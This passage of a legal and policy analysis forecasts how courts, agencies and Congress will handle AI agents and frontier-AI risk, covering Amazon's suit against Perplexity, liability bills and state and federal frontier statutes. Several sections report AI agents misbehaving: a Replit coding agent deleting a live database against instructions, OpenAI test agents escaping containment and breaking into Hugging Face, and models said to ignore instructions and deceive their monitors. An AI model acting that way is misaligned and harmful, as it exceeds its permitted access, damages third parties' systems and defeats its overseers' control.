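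Whether the hacking law applies now depends partly on how engineers build a product, as with the autodialer definition. Ropes & Gray warn that a court might rule differently on an agent that contacts a website directly from its maker's servers. The court wrote that it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and it left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort.

In a footnote to the opinion, the court says Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, as Eric Goldman points out in comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). Soon afterward, in September, Amazon blocked Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta, and told Muse's users that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated the terms they had accepted. On September 21, it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that also relies on contract law, according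 to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

Contract claims over website access can succeed after hacking claims fail. The Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that the analytics company hiQ probably had not broken the hacking law by copying public LinkedIn profiles. But hiQ later accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban because it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

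Even so, contract law applies imperfectly to an agent's maker. Amazon's terms bind its customers, and it has little wish to sue them. To hold Perplexity liable, Amazon must show that the company accepted the terms itself or induced customers to break them. Trespass law is also limited because California's Supreme Court held in 2003 that a computer's owner must show some harm to the machine or its operation, and a single shopper's browser does hardly any.

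In the same comments, Goldman worries that if every website could bar agents by contract, people might break the law by accident whenever they sent one to run an errand. But Goldman also thinks website owners need to be able to keep out hostile traffic.

Ropes & Gray sees growing interest in a statute on access by AI agents, but passing one would force Congress to choose between retailers and AI companies, which are both well organized. Congress has avoided that kind of choice over copyright. The estimate for courts is much higher because many companies are releasing agents and Amazon's case is already under way. A finding about Perplexity's servers is the event most likely to change the outlook. Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's servers did. If evidence showed that those servers contacted Amazon's, the hacking claim could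 revive, and website owners would have less need for contract law or a new statute.

### Injury or loss from an agent's acts

If a human assistant carelessly wires a client's money to the wrong account, the employer is normally liable, even if it chose and supervised the assistant well. This rule doesn't carry over neatly to software. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, which judges often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not a legal agent. If software made the same mistake, the client would have to show that the employer or the developer was itself careless, or that the product was defective.

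In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed a way to close this gap. Much of the law depends on what a person intended, but they argue that AI programs have no intentions. They want courts to apply objective standards instead, such as whether the program's conduct was reasonable, and to hold the people and companies behind it responsible. Otherwise, a business could lower its duty of care by replacing an employee with an AI agent.

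Negligence law compares a defendant's conduct with that of a reasonable person. The comparison is harder for an agent that does something no person could, such as making 10,000 small trades in a minute. A judge would need to decide whether to compare the agent with a careful human, a typical competing product or the safest product available.

California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada made a similar argument in 2024, after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

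AB 316 counts as a new state statute because it names AI, but older law still decides most questions of liability. A defendant can still argue that it acted carefully, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else caused it.

The biggest gap in existing law concerns financial loss. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer told it to change nothing. In most states, someone who suffers only financial loss from a defective product must rely on the contract with the seller, and software contracts usually limit what the seller owes. Physical injuries raise fewer problems, though US judges still disagree about whether software is a product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive defines it as one.

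Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products in the United States and allow federal suits against developers for unreasonably dangerous designs and inadequate warnings. Its definition of harm includes financial injury, so it would help a company that lost its database to an AI agent. States could keep stronger protections.

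The bill expires on January 3, 2027, when Durbin also retires from the Senate. Multiplying starting odds of 0.11 by 0.5 for strong industry opposition, 0.7 for courts that already hear such claims, and 1.3 for sponsors in both parties gives a probability of about 5 percent. The estimate would rise most if Congress agreed to preempt state AI laws and supporters of liability demanded something like the AI LEAD Act in return.

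The 85 percent estimate for the courts covers claims over an agent's actions, such as deleting files or moving money, but not self-driving cars or suits over what a chatbot said. Courts have already let product liability claims over chatbots proceed, and far more people and businesses now give AI control of their accounts and computers. An appeals court ruling that bars recovery for purely financial losses caused by agents would lower this estimate most, because those losses will probably be the most common.

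### Break-ins during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. City & State Pennsylvania (2026) reports that 15 states jointly demanded more transparency from OpenAI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company in September and sued it in San Francisco on November 16. Under the counting rules for reinterpretation, that suit counts as officials applying existing law to this harm within four months.

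The complaint alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). That history supports Bonta's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (quoted in Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

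One of Bonta's two claims is that OpenAI misled the public about its safety and testing, in violation of California's Unfair Competition Law. This is a familiar use of a general duty, and the state doesn't have to show that anyone at OpenAI meant to deceive. Bonta contrasts the company's promises with models that he says ignore instructions and try to deceive the systems monitoring them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

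Fines under that law are $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how a judge counts violations. Eighty incidents would cost OpenAI $200,000, a negligible amount for the company, while one violation for each of a million misled users would cost it $2.5 billion. The state is also seeking OpenAI's profits from the practices and a court order requiring the company to change them.

The other claim, public nuisance, is more ambitious. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as safe streets or clean water. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers critical infrastructure and the public. If the claim succeeds, a judge can order the company to end the danger before another injury occurs. This would fill part of the gap that negligence law leaves.

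OpenAI can argue that its agents entered particular companies' computers and violated no right shared by the public. American courts disagree about how far public nuisance law extends. A California appeals court let counties and cities use it against lead paint makers in 2017, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply it to opioid marketing in 2021. California's precedents favor the state, but the novelty of the claim and the chance of an early settlement favor OpenAI, so 55 percent is a reasonable estimate.

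OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. The reply is a weak legal defense, because a widespread danger can still be a nuisance, but it is a fair argument for a rule that covers every developer.

Congress could write such a rule, probably as part of a broader law on frontier AI. A focusing event and the industry's wish for one national standard raise the estimate, but opposition to strict duties lowers it by about as much. Another escape that shut down a hospital or a power supplier would raise it most. Reporting duties in state frontier AI laws can reveal an escape, but they don't determine who pays for the damage.

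### Why criminal intent is the weakest fit

A person who broke into Hugging Face as these agents did could go to prison. Prosecutors would find it very hard to convict OpenAI for the same acts, because most serious crimes require proof of a guilty state of mind, which is much more than civil claims require.

| Claim or crime | State of mind required |
|---|---|
| Breach of contract | None |
| Misleading the public under California's Unfair Competition Law | None |
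| Negligence | None, if the conduct was unreasonably careless |
| Hacking that causes damage, least serious federal offense | Intent to access a computer without authorization |
| Sending code to damage a computer | Knowledge of sending it and intent to cause damage |

In 1986, Congress revised the hacking law's offense of obtaining information to require that a person access a computer "intentionally" rather than just "knowingly", partly to spare people who open someone else's files by mistake. Even the least serious offense for damaging a computer requires intentional access.

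At the Ninth Circuit argument in Amazon's case, Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" according to a news report on Stockopedia. The court later answered that the assistant is a tool, which affects Perplexity and OpenAI differently. Perplexity's customers were directing its assistant, so the court could treat them as the ones accessing Amazon. OpenAI was running its own test, so if an agent is a tool, prosecutors could plausibly argue that OpenAI used it to access Hugging Face's computers.

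They would still have to prove that OpenAI did so intentionally. A company's intent normally comes from its employees, and no public evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. The agents pursued a goal in a way that would look deliberate in a person, but the law has no settled way to treat that behavior as a company's intent.

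Ayres and Balkin's objective standards don't solve this problem. Making a company pay for unreasonable conduct compensates the victim, whereas a criminal conviction also condemns the company as blameworthy. Judges are reluctant to drop the intent requirement without clear instructions from a legislature, and the rule of lenity makes them more reluctant.

Criminal law works well when a person deliberately tells an agent to hack someone, because that person has the intent the crime requires. A company can also be prosecuted if its carelessness kills someone. The utility PG&E pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a California wildfire that its equipment had started, and prosecutors did not have to prove that it meant to start the fire. Charges against an AI developer would therefore be easier to bring after a fatal accident than after a break-in that exposed only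 data.

Prosecutors have one possible argument, that OpenAI's earlier incidents led managers to expect further break-ins. A jury might believe this after 80 warnings, and courts sometimes treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge. But the hacking law requires intent, which is not quite the same as expecting a result. The 3 percent estimate would change most if an internal message showed that employees saw agents attacking an outside system and chose to let them continue.

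### The European research exemption

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, according to a December 4 Bloomberg report summarized by Reuters. Both companies have disclosed that their agents left test environments and hacked other systems. The AI Act lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

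Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover such tests, The Next Web reported in October. The act exempts research, testing and development of AI models before they go on the market. Testing "in real world conditions" isn't exempt, but the act defines that phrase as a planned trial outside a laboratory, and an escape from a laboratory doesn't fit that definition well.

The Commission can reasonably reply that developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The argument is stronger for models already on sale, because the act's duties certainly apply to those. City & State Pennsylvania reports that the July test involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released, so the Commission may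 have a better case over GPT-5.6 Sol than over the unreleased model.

In recent investigations, the Commission took about 13 months to fine Apple and Meta under EU competition rules for large platforms, and 24 months to fine X under EU rules for online content. An investigation that opens in December 2026 could therefore end by the deadline, but it would be among the first under the new powers, and the companies could offer changes to avoid a fine. If the Commission's opening decision relies on models already on the market, the 20 percent estimate should rise, because the companies could rely much less on the research exemption.

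## Forecast for catastrophic risks from frontier AI

The chance that Congress will pass a binding law on frontier AI by the end of 2028 is about 30 percent, roughly three times the base rate for a widely noticed AI harm. The fear is that a model will help someone make a biological weapon, attack critical infrastructure or do great harm after escaping its developer's control. Models have already escaped from tests and broken into other companies' systems, but none has yet caused a catastrophe, which state laws generally define as roughly 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

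### Why existing law fits poorly

Tort law deters carelessness poorly when the injury could cost more than the company owns. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can't pay more than $100 billion, so its expected liability is only $1 billion. Liability alone would therefore justify spending at most $1 billion to eliminate the risk. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it can arise well short of a catastrophe. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2019 facing roughly $30 billion in wildfire claims.

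Victims would also struggle to prove their case. If a terrorist used a model to design a weapon and killed people with it, the developer would argue that the terrorist's crime, not its own carelessness, caused the deaths.

Airliners and new drugs need a federal agency's approval before they reach the public, but no agency licenses AI models. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes regulating AI somewhat like nuclear material, adds that AI has no agreed scale of danger. The government sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards, while AI developers decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. The proposal also warns that legal protections written for makers of military equipment can shield AI companies when their models fail in defense work.

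President Biden tried to fill part of this gap with an old law, the Defense Production Act of 1950. His Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used it to make developers report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Like the CFPB's circulars, the order was easy for a new administration to remove. But according to CSIS, most state frontier bills still use its computing threshold as their reference point.

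### What existing powers have done

The Trump administration initially opposed most AI regulation. Its position shifted in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. According to CSIS, the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett then said the White House was considering an order to ensure that such models had been "proven safe" before release. But the order Trump issued in June only set up a voluntary program, under which companies can give the government early access to their models.

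The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, runs similar tests by agreement with AI companies. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let officials check a model for dangerous capabilities before it is released to the public, but they do not give CAISI the power to stop the release.

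The government used a binding power on June 12, when an export control directive barred people who are not US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Officials can apply export law before anyone is hurt, which is unusual among existing laws. But export law controls who receives a technology, not how safe the technology is. The directive did nothing to stop US citizens from misusing either model, and it required no testing.

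Officials may also be blocking models informally. In an August blueprint for federal legislation, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria." A company that wants to stay on good terms with the government may delay a model in response to an informal request. Such a request gives a court no formal order to review, and it would not count as reinterpretation in a forecast.

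The administration's broadest step so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on September 29. (The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?*) Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know the standards.

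Breaking the Accord does not violate any statute. But if a company tells the public that an independent auditor has checked its safety controls when none has, the FTC or a state attorney general could treat that claim as deceptive. This is how the FTC came to enforce voluntary privacy policies. The general duty not to deceive would not stop a company from openly withdrawing from the Accord.

### From SB 1047 to Illinois

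Three states have passed statutes that fill some of the gap. The first serious attempt was California's SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and at least $100 million in computing to train. It would have put duties on developers, on the companies that rent them computing power and on auditors. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller ones.

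He also commissioned a report from outside experts, which came out in June 2025 and recommended transparency, outside evaluation and whistleblower protection. Three months later he signed SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it. According to Brookings, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, and penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

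New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, and Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, take the same approach. Both allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

| Bill | Outcome | Outside audit | Ability to shut a model down fully | Whistleblower protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Required | Required | Yes |
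| California SB 53 | Signed, September 2025 | Optional | Not required | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed, December 2025 | Optional | Not required | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, 2026 | Required | Not required | Yes |

CSIS concludes from this history that the strictest bills failed, while modest bills that mirror existing industry practice became law. This is broadly right, but it rests on one failure and three successes, and bills change as they move through the legislature. RAISE began with a duty to hire outside evaluators, which legislators removed after fierce opposition. California legislators added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. It is more accurate to say that legislators tend to remove strict provisions than that strict bills fail. Virginia also fits this pattern. Early drafts of its SB 384 would have licensed independent organizations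 to verify AI safety, but the law that passed in 2026 only orders a study of the idea.

Illinois is the exception because its legislature kept the audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. One explanation is that Illinois acted after Mythos had changed the debate. An outside audit is also less demanding than SB 1047's shutdown requirement, and large developers in Illinois still write their own safety frameworks. By December, six companies had accepted outside auditors under the Accord, so audits were becoming industry practice. That makes Illinois look less like a counterexample, but it also shows that industry practice changes. A forecaster has to judge it at the time of the vote, or almost any law that passes will seem to have mirrored it.

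The finding may soon face a harder test. On November 18, California published recommendations for mandatory safety standards set by the state rather than by developers. The recommendations also cover emergency shutdowns, according to the Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. If the legislature enacts them, a provision resembling the most disputed part of SB 1047 will become law after all. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will decide whether to sign it.

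### The fight over preemption

The companies most affected by these laws would rather have one federal rule. Republicans in Congress first tried to stop state regulation without offering federal requirements to replace it. Their 2025 budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which a proposed compromise would have cut to five years. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

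Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. A president can't repeal a state statute by executive order, so the order's effect depends on judges and on how much states need the money. New York enacted the RAISE Act the same month, and Illinois passed its law in 2026. In March 2026, the White House sent Congress recommendations for a light national framework that would preempt existing and future state laws.

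In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first detailed bargain, a draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined federal duties much like California's with a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. According to a fact sheet from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), the draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, up from an actual budget of $15 million. The fact sheet describes the draft as "federalizing" the California, New York and Illinois laws.

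Safety advocates were divided. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but judged it "net-negative as written" because it preempted so much state law. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a blueprint that OpenAI had published the same week, warned that preemption can start on the day a bill becomes law, while testing methods and qualified assessors take years to develop. Until then, the preempted state rules would have no working federal replacement.

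Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the frontier provisions and introduced them in July as the FRONTIER Act. According to Trahan's office, one supporter linked the bill to a breakout from a developer's test environment that same week. The new preemption clause was narrower. It would bar states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements for frontier models, but would preserve generally applicable laws, rules on how people use AI, and laws protecting minors.

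Like CAN-SPAM, the bill would displace state statutes about the technology but leave general state law available for reinterpretation. California would probably lose the ability to enforce much of SB 53 but could still sue a developer for deception or public nuisance.

Senators were meanwhile negotiating their own bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a September draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. Days later, in a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media told Senate leaders not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The coalition wanted the government to set binding standards and require independent audits, while leaving states free to go further.

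On November 19, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy adopted that position on state law in an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

| Proposal in 2026 | Main provisions | Effect on state frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
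| Great American AI Act draft, June | Safety frameworks, incident reports, licensed outside verifiers, whistleblower protection | Preempts laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Safety frameworks, incident reports, yearly audits, emergency orders | Preempts state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Senate draft, September | Duty of care, federal power to block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws |
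| SAFE AI Act outline, November | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, emergency power to stop a model | Leaves them in force and lets states go further |

The table describes the FRONTIER Act as introduced. Its sponsors revised it in November and will have to reintroduce it in January.

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The FRONTIER Act is the most fully drafted of these proposals, so it is the best guide to what a federal statute might contain. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) describes three tiers of requirements. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to publish a report on it and disclose critical safety incidents. A developer with over $50 million in revenue that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit.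 A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and over $10 billion in spending would need a licensed outside organization to continuously assess whether its safeguards were adequate.

These duties address the weaknesses of tort law. They apply before an injury, and "loss of control" of a model is a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt. A developer would probably have had to report an escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

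The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and the developer could challenge an order before an administrative judge and then in federal court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. A developer might support the bill partly because it would replace the unexplained delays that ARI describes with a narrower power that courts can check.

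One weakness is that the official in charge could raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. If engineers learned to build a dangerous model with less computing, as Newsom feared when he vetoed SB 1047, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it. The autodialer definition became outdated in a similar way. The bill also gives whistleblowers no channel for reporting violations, according to ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes outside audits, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Officials would have 180 days to write the main rules, so a gap between the two is a real risk.

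Bullock was much happier with this version and called it the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere, but thought passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift," according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*.

### What the alarm of autumn 2026 changed

Concern about catastrophic risk grew in Congress in September. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning of a race to build self-improving AI, and Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist there, put the chance that AI destroys humanity within a decade above 10 percent. *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, from Senator Ruben Gallego's office, cites both in asking for a special committee on AI with subpoena power.

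*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce their bill within a week. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by September 29 the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce anything before the election. Nearly three weeks of intense attention had not produced even a formal Senate bill from those talks. One would expect this from the research on focusing events, since the negotiators had a draft but had not agreed on its hardest parts.

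The alarm lasted until the election. More than half of midterm voters told pollsters that AI and data centers weighed heavily in their choice of candidate, according to Hickok and Rotenberg's *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026). That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the question combined AI with data centers, and someone angry about electricity prices near a data center could have answered yes without worrying about catastrophe. A Quinnipiac poll reported in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) found that 91 percent of Americans want safety guardrails for AI, though "guardrails" could mean a published safety plan or a ban.

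Hickok and Rotenberg also recall that in 2023, after the last wave of concern, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer supported bipartisan AI legislation but did much of the Senate's work on it in private meetings. They consider the secrecy a serious mistake. Congress passed no frontier statute, whether or not the secrecy was the cause, so strong interest from the leadership is not enough to produce one.

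### A Democratic Congress and a Republican president

Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027, and many of them want to move quickly. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer for the leadership, has proposed mandatory independent evaluation of the leading AI companies and liability for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). In a letter, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) asks both candidates for a plan on day one and describes the next two years as an "audition" before the presidential election.

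The election improves the odds of a new statute because it gives the winner a promise to keep. Whoever controls the chamber also decides which bills get a vote, and leaders have blocked several popular AI bills by refusing to schedule votes.

But Democrats could hold at most 56 Senate seats, by Hickenlooper's count, so they would need at least four Republicans to end a filibuster. Winning those votes is feasible for a moderate bill. Republicans have already sponsored both House proposals, and Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Republican Josh Hawley was pressing for a vote on an AI bill with Democrat Richard Blumenthal. Winning them is much harder for the boldest ideas, such as the ban on self-improving AI systems that Hickenlooper suggests considering, or the pause on all advanced AI that Senator Bernie Sanders wants.

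Trump will be president for the whole forecast period. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which in a full Senate means 67 votes, including at least 11 Republicans. He can therefore block almost any bill, and the White House has asked for preemption in every major statement on AI legislation. Trump would probably veto a bill that imposed strict duties and left all state laws in place. He is more likely to sign one like the FRONTIER Act, which offers some preemption in return for duties close to the Accord's.

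Democrats have less reason to accept that bargain than they had in July. State laws stay in force if Congress does nothing, California may strengthen its own, and a Democratic president in 2029 might sign a stronger bill. Companies that expect stricter rules later have more reason to accept binding duties now. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have published blueprints for federal legislation. Their support makes a federal statute more likely, although each company would presumably withdraw that support if the duties became too heavy.

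### Probabilities through 2028

For this forecast, a binding frontier statute is a federal law that defines the most capable AI models or their developers and requires a safety framework, an outside audit, an incident report or a test before release. A law that only funds CAISI or authorizes voluntary testing does not count. The deadline is December 31, 2028.

The starting odds are again 0.11, from a base rate of 10 percent. The ratios below are judgments, already reduced where the features overlap.

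| Feature | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Bipartisan proposals are ready and the public is alarmed | 2 |
| The new majority has promised to act | 1.7 |
| The industry wants one national rule | 1.5 |
| Existing law cannot supply the missing duties | 1.5 |
| Organized groups oppose strict duties or preemption | 0.7 |
| The president may veto the bill | 0.8 |
| **All six multiplied** | **4.3** |

Multiplying 0.11 by 4.3 gives odds of about 0.47, or a probability of 32 percent. Estimating each stage of a bill's passage gives a similar answer. If the House has an 80 percent chance of passing a frontier AI bill, the Senate then has a 50 percent chance of agreeing to some version of it, and that version has a 75 percent chance of becoming law once it reaches the president, the overall probability is 30 percent.

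| Question, with a deadline of December 31, 2028 | Author's estimate |
|---|---|
| Will Congress pass a binding frontier statute? | 30% |
| Will the federal government act under existing powers alone, without such a statute? | 60% |
| Will it do neither? | 10% |
| Will a federal statute preempt the main duties in any state frontier law? | 20% |

The first three estimates add up to 100 percent, and the preemption question is separate. The statute estimate is consistent with the earlier 10 percent estimate for a federal duty to contain agents during testing, because a frontier law could easily require audits and reports without imposing that duty.

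The president's position would change the first estimate more than another hearing or open letter would. If Trump endorsed one of these bills, the ratio for the veto would rise from 0.8 to perhaps 1.5, and the forecast to 47 percent. A firm threat to veto every bill with binding duties might lower the ratio to 0.4 and the forecast to 19 percent. An AI disaster that killed dozens of people could raise the forecast above 60 percent, because the proposals are already written. If neither chamber has voted on a frontier bill by the end of 2027, the estimate should fall to about 15 percent, because presidential campaigns will take up much of 2028.

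"Existing powers alone" requires a new, publicly reported federal action after December 5, 2026, that restricts a frontier model or penalizes its developer over catastrophic risk. Another export directive would count, but a voluntary agreement or a private request to delay a release would not. If Congress passes no statute, the chance of such an action is about 85 percent, because the administration has already used export controls this way and models keep getting more capable. The chance isn't higher mainly because officials may continue to get what they want informally.

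The 20 percent estimate for preemption assumes a 60 percent chance that a binding federal statute, if enacted, would displace state frontier laws, which accounts for 18 points. The other 2 points cover preemption without binding duties, which would most likely pass in the last weeks of the current Congress. Court rulings against state laws do not count, because the estimate covers only preemption by Congress. If the SAFE AI Act's sponsors win support from Senate Republicans while keeping the promise of a federal floor, a frontier statute becomes more likely and preemption less likely.
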